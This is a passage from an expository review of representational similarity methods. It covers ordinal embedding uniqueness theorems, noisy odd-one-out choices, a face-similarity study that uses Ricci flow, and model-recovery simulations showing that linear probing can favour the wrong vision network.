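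These constructions show what is possible, but not what ordinary training produces. Braun and colleagues cite evidence that training tends to favour certain efficient solutions, and the geometry of their digit network reflected the task before they altered it. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights gives nonlinear networks a unique geometry, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output.

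Still, training alone doesn't always lead to one geometry. Theiss and colleagues trained tiny networks on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The solutions fell into two families whose similarity tables were nearly uncorrelated. Both families gave the same answers on the task but computed different functions on inputs outside it.

### How enough choices could fix a geometry

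The argument from geometries A and B weakens as items are added. With four items, the distances have a lot of room to vary, but every further item adds comparisons that the geometry must satisfy. Roger Shepard argued in 1966 that if the items filled a whole space, the order of their distances would determine the geometry apart from its scale, rotation, reflection and position. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved that two arrangements of a large finite set of points must be nearly the same, apart from those same properties, if they agree on which of any two distances is shorter.

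Their result uses comparisons between any two pairs, such as whether a is closer to b than c is to d. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, showed that it is enough to compare pairs that share an item, such as whether a is closer to b than to c.

The proof is easiest to follow on a plane. Suppose two arrangements agree on every comparison and their items fill the plane without gaps. If two items are equally far from a third in one arrangement, they must be equally far from it in the other, since any difference would reverse a comparison involving some nearby item. Equilateral triangles therefore stay equilateral. Two such triangles that share a side form a diamond, and the midpoint between its far corners is also the midpoint of the shared side, so midpoints stay midpoints. Straight lines then stay straight, and evenly spaced points along them stay evenly spaced. The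 two arrangements can therefore differ only by a rotation, reflection, shift or uniform rescaling.

Odd-one-out choices reveal slightly less than these theorems assume. If y and z are the closest pair among x, y and z, a system picks x, and we don't learn whether y or z is nearer to x. But when items are dense, we can find out by using another item w on the opposite side of x, further from x than y is but nearer than z. From x, y and w, the system picks w, which shows that xy is shorter than xw. From x, w and z, it picks z, which shows that xw is shorter than xz. So y must be nearer to x than z is. Near the edge of the space there may be no suitable w, but Arias-Castro's theorem for infinitely many items needs only comparisons among close neighbours.

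The reply therefore holds under its assumptions. If a person and a model both chose by comparing Euclidean distances in spaces with the same number of dimensions, and they agreed on every triplet from a dense set of items, their geometries would have to match.

### Too few items and too many dimensions

The points in any finite set can usually move slightly without changing the order of the distances between them, as *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) notes. How far they can move depends on how densely they fill the space. When every pair of distances has been compared, Arias-Castro's bound on the error is proportional to the largest gap between points. With n points in d dimensions, this gap shrinks no faster than n<sup>−1/d</sup>.

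For the 360 rocks in Sanders and colleagues' eight-dimensional spaces, n<sup>−1/d</sup> is 0.48. For 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions, as in the human THINGS embedding, it is 0.89, close to the value of 1 for a single item. Halving this value would take 256 times as many items in eight dimensions, and about 70 billion billion times as many in 66. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for a set like THINGS, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound, particularly if only a few dimensions matter for most objects.

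Real objects may also form separate clusters, such as animals and vehicles, with nothing in between, but this is less of a problem. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, showed that the items need to be dense in only part of the space. Once that part is fixed, the order of an outlying item's distances to the points in it determines where the item lies.

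The theorems also assume that both arrangements have the same number of dimensions, whereas a network layer may have thousands more than a human embedding. For example, a row of points one unit apart can be bent so that every step is at right angles to all the earlier ones, which takes a new dimension for each step. Points k steps apart were at distance k and are now at distance √k. The distances change but their order doesn't, so the choices stay the same however long the row is. This change has little effect on RSA, since the rank correlation between the old and new distances is 1 and the Pearson correlation for a long row is about 0.97.

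### Noisy answers

People often disagree about a triplet, but the theorems assume that all answers are correct and consistent. Arias-Castro and colleagues write that they see no elegant and useful way to extend their continuous model to missing or noisy comparisons.

Noise can nevertheless help, because it makes choice frequencies informative. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, prove that noisy comparisons can reveal the distances among a finite set of items, provided we know how distances translate into probabilities. The softmax rule shows how this works. For the triplet a, b and c, with similarity equal to minus the distance and a temperature of 1,

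$$\log\frac{p(c\text{ is odd})}{p(b\text{ is odd})}=d_{ac}-d_{ab}$$

which is 4 in geometry A and 1 in geometry B. Enough such differences determine every distance except for one unknown constant that we could add to all of them. In their version, which uses squared distances, Jain and colleagues show that only one value of the constant is possible when the number of items exceeds d + 2. A Pearson correlation between RDMs of squared distances would ignore the constant anyway.

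For n objects in d dimensions, the number of comparisons has to grow roughly as dn log n. For 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions, this is about 0.9 million, multiplied by an unknown constant, so the 4.70 million THINGS choices may well be enough. This result defends choice-derived geometries better than the theorems about exact comparisons do, because it applies to realistic numbers of items. But it holds only if the formula for the probabilities is right and the answers vary because of noise, not because people have different geometries. Pooled human choices can violate the second condition, as in the example of people who group by colour or by kind.

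### Partial agreement

The uniqueness theorems apply when two systems agree on every comparison. In practice, even a perfect model of the THINGS choices could match only about two-thirds of individual answers, and real models match fewer. Whether near-perfect agreement would imply nearly matching geometries depends on which triplets the agreement covers.

Suppose a large set of objects falls into 20 equal, tight and well-separated categories. Three objects drawn at random all come from the same category in about one draw in 400. A model could therefore scramble the arrangement within every category and still agree with people on more than 99% of triplets. The overall RDM correlation might also stay high, as with Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks.

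Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examined a related problem for models that give a probability to each possible answer, including image classifiers and language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear transformation turns one representation into the other. The representations can still differ by this transformation, as with the matrix G, so models with identical probabilities can have different RDMs.

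If the probabilities are only nearly identical, the representations can differ much more. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that placed the clusters for different labels in different orders. As the models became more confident, the difference between their probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet the similarity of their representations stayed at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though that measure is unaffected by invertible linear transformations. A confident model gives nearly all the probability to one label, so the arrangement of the other labels hardly affects its output.

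They also trained the same image classifier twice. The two versions performed about equally well, but the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. Their output probabilities were not especially close, so this example shows only that models with similar performance can have different geometries, not that models with similar outputs can. The classifier also had to arrange ten categories in only two dimensions. In separate tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

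### Which geometry the choices come from

Even with perfect and complete data, we can recover only the geometry that the system used for its comparisons. If a readout transforms the hidden layer first, we recover the transformed geometry. In the two-layer example, we would recover geometry A from the choices whether the hidden layer had geometry A or B.

The formula that Avitan and Golan use to predict odd-one-out choices shows what this means for model evaluation. They put a model's representations in the rows of a matrix X and multiply it by a matrix W, which gives the similarity table

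$$S=(XW)(XW)^{\mathsf T}$$

In a zero-shot evaluation, W leaves the layer's activations unchanged, so the choices come directly from them. With linear probing, researchers fit W to human choices. A good match then shows that some linear transformation of the activations predicts human choices well, which is weaker evidence about the layer itself.

Zero-shot evaluation avoids a fitted readout, but researchers still have to choose a rule for comparing items. Under Euclidean distance, geometry A makes c the odd one out among a, b and c. Under cosine similarity, a and b are the least similar pair, so the system would never pick c, and a and b would tie as the odd one out. The theorems about Euclidean distances don't apply directly to choices made with cosine similarity.

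When a model answers in text, many layers come between an internal representation and the answer, and these layers can transform the representation in ways that no single matrix W describes.

### Choice-derived and internal RDMs

The claim that matching choices can come from different geometries is ambiguous, because a model can have two kinds of RDM. If we derive both the human RDM and the model's RDM from choices, using the same triplets and procedure, then when the choices fully agree, the RDMs must also agree, since they summarize the same data.

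For the systems with geometries A and B, counting how often each pair stays together gives a distance of 0 for ab and cd and 1 for every other pair. The choice-derived RDMs therefore correlate at 1, while the internal ones correlate at 0.30. When the choice-derived RDMs are computed from choice probabilities at a temperature of 1 instead of single choices, their correlation falls to 0.77, because the probabilities contain some information about the sizes of the distances. But if both systems make their choices from the same outputs, as in the two-layer example, even the RDMs based on probabilities are identical.

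The claim is therefore about the model's internal RDM. A common test compares that RDM with a human RDM derived from choices. The two can match poorly even when the model's choices agree well with human choices, as an experiment with faces illustrates.

Confusing the two kinds of RDM can make evidence look stronger than it is. In Du and colleagues' work, the human and model embeddings of the THINGS objects both came from choices, so their resemblance is a finding about behaviour. Ramidi and Scharp nonetheless include this work among the studies that uncover a shared geometry. The resemblance is still informative, because an embedding shows patterns that a count of matching choices would miss.

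## An experiment with faces in which choices matched better than geometry

In *Geometry matters* (2025), Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues studied a network trained to predict people's odd-one-out choices about faces. It predicted choices about still pictures and rotating heads almost equally well, but for the rotating heads, the geometry of its trained layer matched the human geometry much less closely. They conclude that matching people's choices does not guarantee matching their geometry, and that ordinary RSA can miss the difference. The first conclusion is fairly well supported, though some of the best evidence for it comes from the earlier behavioural study rather than their new analysis.

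### The faces and the human choices

That earlier study is Hofmann, Ciston and colleagues (2024), *Dynamic presentation in 3D modulates face similarity judgments*. It used 3D heads that software had reconstructed from portraits of 50 women and 50 men. Participants did the odd-one-out task online. One group saw still frontal views of the heads, and the other saw the heads rotate continuously.

Published counts for the study differ, mostly because they count different things. The hundred faces form 161,700 triplets, the number of trials Torbati and colleagues give in their main text. Hofmann and colleagues count 323,400 unique trials, one for each triplet in each condition. The number of judgments is higher because some triplets were judged more than once. *FaceSim* (Hofmann, 2024), a notebook of the study's results, lists 194,261 judgments of still faces and 185,473 of rotating ones. Torbati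 and colleagues attribute the 194,261 judgments to all 2,710 participants, but according to the notebook, those judgments came from the still condition, which 1,397 people completed. The other 1,313 judged rotating faces. Hofmann and colleagues report 2,605 participants instead of 2,710, perhaps because they excluded some people later.

People often disagreed about single triplets, and a choice made in one condition matched the choice for the same triplet in the other only 48% of the time. But when Hofmann and colleagues pooled the judgments to estimate how similar people found each pair of faces, the estimates from the two conditions correlated at 0.93. Chin-to-cheek distance, eye size and nose shape mattered most in both conditions. When the heads rotated, people disagreed less, and the ratio of face width to height and the length of the upper face mattered more.

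Gender influenced the choices but did not fully determine them. About 76% of the triplets contain both women and men. If people had always picked the face whose gender differed from the other two in those triplets and guessed in the rest, a model following the same rule would have been right 84% of the time. The noise ceilings were much lower, at 66% for still faces and 69% for rotating ones.

### Training a network on the choices

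VGG-Face is an image network trained to recognise people from photographs. The version for this experiment keeps most of the original network, with its weights frozen, to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers. A new layer converts these into 300 numbers. A decision block then takes the 300 numbers for each of the three faces, arranged in pairs, and produces three scores. The face with the highest score is the network's choice.

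Training adjusted the new layer and the decision block together to make the human choices as probable as possible. Each condition had its own network, but both networks worked from single pictures, so the one trained on choices about rotating heads never processed the rotation.

Hofmann's notebook gives the accuracy of the best network in each condition. It also gives the accuracy of the best VICE embedding, which is a useful comparison because VICE doesn't have to work from pictures.

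| | Still | Rotating |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Trained network | 57.0% | 57.8% |
| VICE embedding | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Noise ceiling | 66.3% | 68.7% |

To correct for the noise ceiling, we can rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and the ceiling scores 1:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/3}{\text{ceiling}-1/3}$$

This gives 0.72 for still faces and 0.69 for rotating ones, as Torbati and colleagues report. Hofmann's notebook instead divides accuracy by the ceiling, which gives 86% and 84%. Those figures are higher, but guessing scores about 50% on that scale.

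### From nearest neighbours to a new distance

About half the distances in an ordinary RDM for these faces are between a woman's face and a man's, so a network can score fairly well just by separating the genders, as with Mehta and Bonner's broad categories. Torbati and colleagues wanted a measure that depends more on which faces are close neighbours.

The method first turns each set of distances into a graph by linking each face to its 5 to 10 nearest neighbours, with the number depending on how crowded that part of the space is. Every link starts with a length of 1, so the graph records which faces are neighbours but not how far apart they are. The method needs only distances, so it works for both network layers and human judgments.

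The next step is to compute the curvature of each link, using a definition that the mathematician Yann Ollivier introduced in 2007. Imagine one unit of sand for each face, spread evenly over that face's neighbours. For two linked faces x and y, the Wasserstein distance W is the least work needed to turn x's pile into y's, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it travels. With d for the distance between the two faces, the Ollivier-Ricci curvature is

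$$\kappa_{xy}=1-\frac{W(m_x,m_y)}{d(x,y)}$$

where m<sub>x</sub> and m<sub>y</sub> are the two piles. Curvature is positive when the two faces have many neighbours in common, since little sand has to move. It is negative when the link is a bridge between groups that otherwise have little contact.

In an example with six faces, there are two groups. Faces p, q and r are all linked to one another, and so are s, t and u. One further link joins r to s.

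For the link between p and q, half of p's sand is on q and half on r, while half of q's is on p and half on r. The half on r stays in place, and the half on q moves one step to p. The work is 0.5, so the curvature is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

For the bridge between r and s, r's sand starts with a third on each of p, q and s, and must end with a third on each of r, t and u. The plan that requires the least work moves one third from p to r (one step), one third from s to t (one step) and one third from q to u (three steps). The work is 5/3, so the curvature is −2/3.

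Ricci flow then changes the length of every link according to its curvature:

$$w_{\text{new}}=d-\kappa\,d$$

Substituting the formula for κ shows that the new length is W, the work of moving the sand. The table gives the result of one round.

| Links | Curvature | Old length | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| pq, tu | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pr, qr, st, su | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| rs | −0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |

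The links inside the groups are now shorter, and the bridge is longer. The shortest route from p to t was three times as long as the link from p to q, and it is now six times as long (0.67 + 1.67 + 0.67 = 3, compared with 0.5).

Torbati and colleagues repeat this for 30 rounds. The new distance between two faces is the length of the shortest route between them through the final graph, and a table of these distances is an RDM. The idea comes from Ni, Lin and colleagues (2018), who adapted a process that Richard Hamilton devised in 1982 for smooth curved spaces to find matching nodes in different networks, in *Network Alignment by Discrete Ollivier-Ricci Flow*.

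### What the flow showed

In the still condition, the flow-based RDMs of people and the trained network correlated at 0.63, and both contained clear blocks for women and men. In the rotating condition, the correlation was only 0.33, and the human RDM still had both blocks but the network's did not. The correlation in the rotating condition was 0.54 with Euclidean distance and 0.43 with cosine distance.

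The notebook also allows a comparison of the two conditions using ordinary RSA, which shows a much smaller decline. The Spearman correlation between the 300-number layer and human judgments was 0.78 for still faces and 0.72 for rotating ones.

The curvatures changed too. Torbati and colleagues fitted the distribution of curvatures in each graph with one or more bell curves and used the flow to divide each graph into communities of closely linked faces. Modularity measures how much more often links fall inside communities than chance would predict.

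| Graph | Centres of the bell curves | Communities | Share of possible links present within communities | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, still | 0.18 and −0.08 | 7 | 0.60 | 34.7 |
| People, rotating | 0.19 and −0.10 | 8 | 0.68 | 31.5 |
| Trained network, still | 0.21 and −0.08 | 6 | 0.52 | 36.0 |
| Trained network, rotating | 0.07 | 6 | 0.57 | 21.6 |
| Original VGG-Face | 0.01 | 3 | 0.32 | 11.8 |

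The human graphs have one set of links inside tight groups and another between groups, and so does the network trained on still faces. In the network trained on rotating heads, the links form a single bell curve, as they do in the original VGG-Face.

Torbati and colleagues also measured how far apart the graphs are in two ways. One is the Wasserstein distance again, this time between two distributions of curvatures. It ignores which faces the links join, so two graphs could have a distance of zero while grouping entirely different people together. The other, the heat distance, does depend on the faces. It imagines putting one unit of heat on a face, letting it spread along the links for a time t, and comparing where it ends up in the two graphs:

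$$\left\lVert e^{-tL_1}-e^{-tL_2}\right\rVert_F^2$$

L₁ and L₂ are matrices describing each graph's links, and the formula adds up the squared differences over every starting face and end point. On artificial data, the heat distance was larger between two differently shaped sets of points than between one set and a smoothly distorted copy of it, as it should be.

| | People and trained network | People and VGG-Face | Trained network and VGG-Face |
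|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, still | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein, rotating | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Heat, still | 1.60 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| Heat, rotating | 1.69 | 2.08 | 1.79 |

In the rotating condition, the trained network seems to have moved part of the way from the original VGG-Face towards people, though less far than its counterpart in the still condition. Torbati and colleagues write that it was closer to VGG-Face than to people, but their measurements don't support this. It was equally far from both by the Wasserstein distance and slightly closer to people by the heat distance. Its modularity was about halfway between the two, and its number of communities was closer to the human one. The single bell curve did resemble VGG-Face.

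The clearest difference was in the women's faces, which people grouped together in both conditions but the network trained on rotating heads did not cluster coherently. For each face, Torbati and colleagues correlated its distances to all the other faces in the human RDM with the same distances in the network's RDM. In the still condition, the correlations were high for every distance measure. In the rotating condition, they were clearly lower for women's faces than for men's.

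This split was particularly visible with ordinary Euclidean distance, so the problem could be found without curvature or Ricci flow, but only by looking at individual rows of the RDM as well as the score for the whole table.

### Whether rotation explains the mismatch

Torbati and colleagues suggest that the network could not reproduce human representational geometry because it was built for still pictures. On this view, people who see a head rotate form a richer, three-dimensional impression of it, and a network can learn to predict their choices without that information.

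I think this is the weakest part of the paper's argument, because the human geometry hardly changed between conditions. The two human matrices correlated at 0.93 overall, and at 0.84 among women's faces and 0.88 among men's, so the split between women and men doesn't fully explain their similarity. If the network trained on still faces has a layer that correlates at 0.78 with the first human matrix, we would expect that layer to correlate at roughly 0.72 with the second (0.78 × 0.93, assuming the network's errors are unrelated to the differences between conditions). That would match the result for the network trained on rotating heads.

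People also showed little sign of relying more on three-dimensional shape when the heads rotated. Hofmann compared the human matrices with the reconstruction software's settings for each head. The shape settings correlated with human judgments at 0.26 for still faces and 0.25 for rotating ones, and the texture settings at 0.47 and 0.48. People did give more weight to a few proportions of the face in the rotating condition, but that change was modest compared with the fall from 0.63 to 0.33.

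One could test this directly by using the flow-based distance to compare the network trained on still faces with the human matrix for rotating heads. If the correlation stayed near 0.6, a network built for still pictures could evidently represent the human geometry, and the explanation would have to be something about the training.

Chance differences in training could have affected the comparison, because it uses only one network per condition. Torbati and colleagues report small standard deviations for the Wasserstein and heat distances, but they got these by repeating the calculation on random subsets of 70 faces. The standard deviations therefore measure how much the results depend on the choice of faces, not how much they would vary if the network were retrained from different starting weights.

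The flow-based distance may also be more sensitive to noise than an ordinary distance. Each pair of faces appeared in about 118 trials in the still condition and 112 in the rotating one, so the share of trials in which a pair stayed together has a standard error of about 0.04. Errors of that size barely affect the broad pattern but can change which faces count as the nearest five or ten. Without a noise ceiling for flow-based RDMs, it is hard to know how poor a correlation of 0.33 is. But noise can't easily explain the fall between conditions, since both had about the same amount of human data and people agreed slightly more about rotating heads. The general pattern also persisted when Torbati and colleagues allowed more neighbours per face.

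### Whether choices really matched better than geometry

The broader claim, that the network's choices matched people better than its geometry did, does not depend on the explanation and has better support. The most direct evidence is in Hofmann's notebook, which uses ordinary RSA to compare human judgments with three stages of the network.

| Spearman correlation with human judgments | Still | Rotating |
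|---|---|---|
| Best layer of the original VGG-Face | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trained 300-number layer | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Output of the decision block | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The decisions matched people equally well in both conditions, and better than the layer that fed them in both. After training, the 300-number layer also matched people much better than anything in the original network did, even for rotating heads, which is further evidence that it did not simply revert to VGG-Face.

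The network's design makes such a gap unsurprising. Training rewarded correct choices and didn't constrain the distances in the 300-number layer. The decision block applies learned filters to the 300 numbers rather than computing Euclidean or cosine distances between faces, so it can compensate for differences in the layer below, like the readouts in the previous section. But it has only about a thousand weights, compared with 1.2 million in the layer, which limits what it can correct.

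The results for women's faces suggest that it did correct something. About 38% of all triplets contain two women's faces and one man's, so the network's accuracy would probably have suffered if its decisions had lost the female cluster as its geometry did. But among women's faces, its decisions matched human judgments slightly better for rotating heads (0.80) than for still ones (0.74).

The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on the measure. For what appears to be the same layer in the rotating condition, Hofmann's analysis gives a correlation with people of 0.72, while Torbati and colleagues report 0.54, 0.43 or 0.33, depending on the distance used. The correlation varies more among ordinary measures than it does between cosine distance and the flow-based distance. Saying that ordinary RSA missed the mismatch is also an overstatement, since nobody would take a correlation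 of 0.43 or 0.54 as proof that two geometries are the same.

The network's choices were not an especially close match either, at 9 percentage points below the noise ceiling for still faces and 11 below for rotating ones. Some of the difference in geometry may therefore reflect choices the network got wrong, rather than correct choices made from a different geometry. Applying the flow-based distance to the decisions as well as to the layer would help separate these explanations. If the decisions also scored much lower for rotating heads, the mismatch would be partly behavioural.

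Torbati and colleagues derived their human RDM from the pooled choices of more than a thousand people. They describe the network as failing to reconstruct the geometry of human perception, but their result shows a mismatch with the geometry of average human choices, not necessarily with anyone's internal geometry.

These findings come from one family of networks and one set of computer-generated faces, as Torbati and colleagues acknowledge, although later work has compared several kinds of network on faces chosen to make the models disagree. In *Explainable AI methods for human-aligned face perception*, Gihlein (2026) trained a network with the same design on similarities computed from a layer of VGG-Face instead of on human judgments, to compare which parts of the face this network and the one trained on human judgments rely on. The VGG-Face version could also be a useful control because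 researchers know the geometry behind its training data, which they don't for people. They could therefore check directly whether learning the choices also reproduces the distances.

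## Whether fitting models to human choices identifies the right model

The face network's new layer and decision block both learned from human choices. A more common method, called linear probing, leaves the network unchanged and fits one linear transformation of its activations to human choices. This makes most models far better at predicting what people choose, but the model that predicts best after fitting may not be the one that represents objects most like people do. Fitting can help a wrong model as much as the right one, and in simulations with a typical amount of data, a wrong model predicts choices best more than half the time.

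### How linear probing works

Linear probing multiplies the activations of a layer with p units by a p × p matrix W before computing the similarities used in the softmax rule. In zero-shot evaluation, W is the identity matrix.

To fit W, Avitan and Golan minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(\text{human choice in trial }t)+\lambda\,\min_{\gamma}\lVert W-\gamma I\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction, as in SPoSE. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the difference between W and the nearest matrix that only rescales the space uniformly. This penalty equals ‖W‖² − tr(W)²/p, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries and tr(W) is the sum of the diagonal ones. An older penalty used ‖W‖² alone, which shrinks W towards zero when λ is large and so makes all three choices equally likely. The newer penalty instead pulls the model back to its zero-shot predictions.

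To turn geometry A into geometry B, W has to multiply the first coordinate by 4, divide the second by 4 and leave the third alone. The squared entries of W add up to 17.06 and its diagonal entries add up to 5.25, so the penalty is λ(17.06 − 5.25²/3) = 7.88λ. Doubling all three coordinates would incur no penalty, since it leaves the relative distances unchanged. If λ is small, a model with geometry A can predict the choices of a person with geometry B as well as a model with geometry B can.

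There are still good reasons to fit. Even a model that processes pictures much as people do is unlikely to weight every feature the same way. For example, a network trained on ImageNet has to tell more than a hundred breeds of dog apart, but the features that distinguish breeds hardly matter when someone compares a dog with a lorry and a spoon. People also differ in how they weight features. For some purposes, such as controlling a device from brain signals, accurate prediction is all that matters.

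Avitan and Golan applied both methods to the THINGS choices with 20 vision networks, always testing on pictures left out of the fitting. The table shows how often five of the networks predicted the human choice. The last column is 1 minus the correlation between a network's RDMs before and after fitting, so a higher number means fitting changed the geometry more.

| Network | Zero-shot | One weight per unit | Full W | Change in geometry |
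|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% | 0.17 |
| ViT-L/16 (image classifier) | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 0.21 |
| SimCLR | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% | 0.48 |
| DINOv2 | 41.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% | 0.54 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (image classifier) | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% | 0.62 |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.5% | 0.44 |

Fitting raised every network's score and narrowed the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 percentage points to 9. SimCLR rose from seventeenth place to fifth, and CLIP caught up with ViT-L/16, which had been 6 points ahead. With a full W, no network was significantly better than all the others.

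### A contest with a known winner

We can't check which of these rankings is right, because nobody knows the true human representation. Avitan and Golan therefore ran a *model recovery* study, in which they replaced people with a model whose representation is known and tested whether the analysis identified that model.

The researchers first fitted each of the 20 networks to 4.5 million THINGS choices and set its temperature so that its answers varied as much as human ones. One network then stood in for people and generated answers to new triplets. For all 20 networks, including the stand-in, the researchers reset W to the identity matrix and refitted it to some of these artificial answers. Each network then predicted the stand-in's answers about pictures not yet used. The analysis succeeded if the stand-in's own predictions were the most accurate.

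Each of the 20 networks served as the stand-in with 30 random samples of triplets, giving 600 contests for each amount of data. Picking a winner at random would be right 5% of the time.

| Artificial choices used for fitting | Contests won by the right network |
|---|---|
| Thousands | under 20% |
| 100,000 | under 50% |
| 4.2 million | under 80% |

Few experiments collect more than 100,000 choices. Even with the largest amount of data, about as much as the whole THINGS dataset, the wrong model won more than a fifth of the comparisons, and accuracy had levelled off by then.

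Adding ten networks, most of them trained on pictures with captions, lowered the success rate to about 70% with 4.2 million choices. In this larger group, Avitan and Golan found that the winner had the same type of training as the stand-in (labels, captions or neither) in 73.7% of contests. It had the same type of architecture, out of only two possibilities, in 70.3%. Many of the errors were therefore between networks that differed in training or architecture. A researcher who wanted to know only whether human vision resembles a network trained on captions could also have been misled.

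### Why a wrong model can win

The same CLIP network repeatedly ranked first when another network had produced the answers. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second at predicting their own answers.

The size of W could contribute to the poor model recovery, but it can't be the main cause. Each fit used about 989 pictures, and 17 of the 20 networks have more units than that. If a network's responses to those pictures are linearly independent, which is typical when there are more units than pictures, then for any similarity table of the pictures, some W will produce it. Without the penalty, those 17 networks could all have fitted the artificial answers equally well and differed only in their predictions for new pictures. But when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 most important directions of variation, so that every W had the same size and no network had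 more dimensions than pictures, recovery did not improve.

The change in geometry is a better explanation. Before fitting, the RDMs of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting to human choices moved them all towards the geometry of VICE, the embedding derived from those choices, and so towards one another. Some networks kept little of their original geometry. The RDM of Inception-ResNet-v2 after fitting correlated at only 0.38 with its RDM before fitting, and the RDMs of two different networks often correlate at least that strongly.

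Avitan and Golan then used regression to predict the margin by which the stand-in beat each rival. The margin was larger when fitting to human choices had greatly changed the rival's geometry, and smaller when it had greatly changed the stand-in's. The first effect was about twice as strong as the second. The margin was also smaller when the stand-in's fitted representation spread its variation over many dimensions. With another measure of dimensionality, this last effect disappeared, but the two effects of geometry change remained. With only 20 networks, these estimates are not very precise.

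The results suggest why CLIP kept predicting the answers best. Avitan and Golan fitted every stand-in to human choices, so its answers are roughly human. To predict those answers, the stand-in has to relearn its transformation from fewer pictures, while the penalty pulls it back towards its original geometry. A network such as Inception-ResNet-v2 has a lot to relearn. CLIP needs little adjustment, whichever network produced the answers, because it starts close to the human geometry.

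Another possible reason for near-ties is that very different networks have a lot in common. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different architectures, tasks and training data represent natural images with a shared set of dimensions. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain activity. If human choices also depend mainly on shared dimensions, we can learn little from them about how the networks differ.

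### Prediction against identification

Avitan and Golan repeated the contests with more restricted versions of W, applying the same restriction to the stand-in and its rivals. The right network won more often when W had less freedom, but the networks also predicted real human choices less well. However, a W with only 30 columns predicted human choices as well as a full one (55.7% on average, compared with 55.5%). Zero-shot evaluation, the most restricted case, lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

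The correct network has an advantage in a zero-shot comparison because it has nothing to relearn. Its predictions are already the exact probabilities that generated the answers, so another network can do better only by chance.

This doesn't make zero-shot evaluation a safe way to study people, because the simulation assumes that people's choices come from the representation without further transformation. Suppose a person's visual system has geometry A, but the person's readout stretches it into geometry B before comparing the items. Zero-shot evaluation would then score a model with geometry B higher than one with geometry A, even though geometry A matches the person's visual system exactly. Linear probing with a weak penalty would score the two models equally.

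Avitan and Golan suggest using what we know about biology, or about how people differ, to limit which transformations are allowed. They also suggest forbidding negative values in the fitted representation, so that features can't cancel one another out. Either restriction would help only if it resembles how people's readouts work.

### How far the simulations apply

The success rates depend on a strict rule that counts a contest as a failure even if the right network comes second by a tiny margin, without testing whether the margin is significant. A careful researcher would report many of these results as ties. But some networks ranked below second on average on their own answers, even with 4.2 million choices and 30 different samples, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for those failures.

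In another way, the contests were easier than real research, because the true network was always among the candidates, whereas no existing model is an exact copy of the human visual system. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier study by Han, Poggio and Cheung that tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on noiseless activations. CKA ranked the right network first when it was a candidate, but otherwise was poor at telling whether the data came from a convolutional network or a transformer, the two main families of image network. CKA involves no fitting, so the difficulty isn't limited to flexible methods.

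The simulations also covered only the THINGS odd-one-out task. Avitan and Golan caution that their figures don't apply to brain recordings, where each picture yields many continuous measurements instead of one choice out of three.

A similar problem appears with brain data. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) predicts one person's visual responses from either another person's brain or a model, then examines which dimensions of the responses each prediction recovers. When two human brains predicted a third person's responses about equally well, they also recovered similar dimensions. The recovered dimensions differed more in comparisons involving models, even when accuracies were within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of 29 pairs of a trained and an untrained network with the same architecture, they differed more than in 90% of the brain pairs. Comparing recovered dimensions can therefore distinguish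 models whose accuracy scores are nearly the same.

### Choosing faces on which models disagree

When models mostly agree about random pictures, collecting more choices about random pictures is an inefficient way to separate them. Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem with faces in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*. They had 26 people arrange 232 pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked, then compared 16 models. The faces came from the Basel Face Model, a graphics program based on 3D scans of 200 adults that describes each face by its shape and texture settings. Distances between these settings predicted people's judgments as well as leading neural networks did, even though the settings come from the program, not from analyzing the picture.

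Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, therefore designed faces to make models disagree. They trained six networks with the same architecture, VGG-16, on different tasks:

- Two learned to identify people, one from synthetic faces made with the Basel Face Model and the other from photographs.
- Two were autoencoders, which learn to compress a picture and rebuild it. Again, one used synthetic faces and the other photographs.
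- One learned inverse rendering, which means working out the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting settings that produced a synthetic face.
- One learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's object categories.

To find useful face pairs, Guo and colleagues treated each network in turn as the true model and scored a set of pairs by

$$u=-e^{-10x},\qquad x=\psi(m,\text{another copy of }m)-\max_{m'\ne m}\psi(m,m')$$

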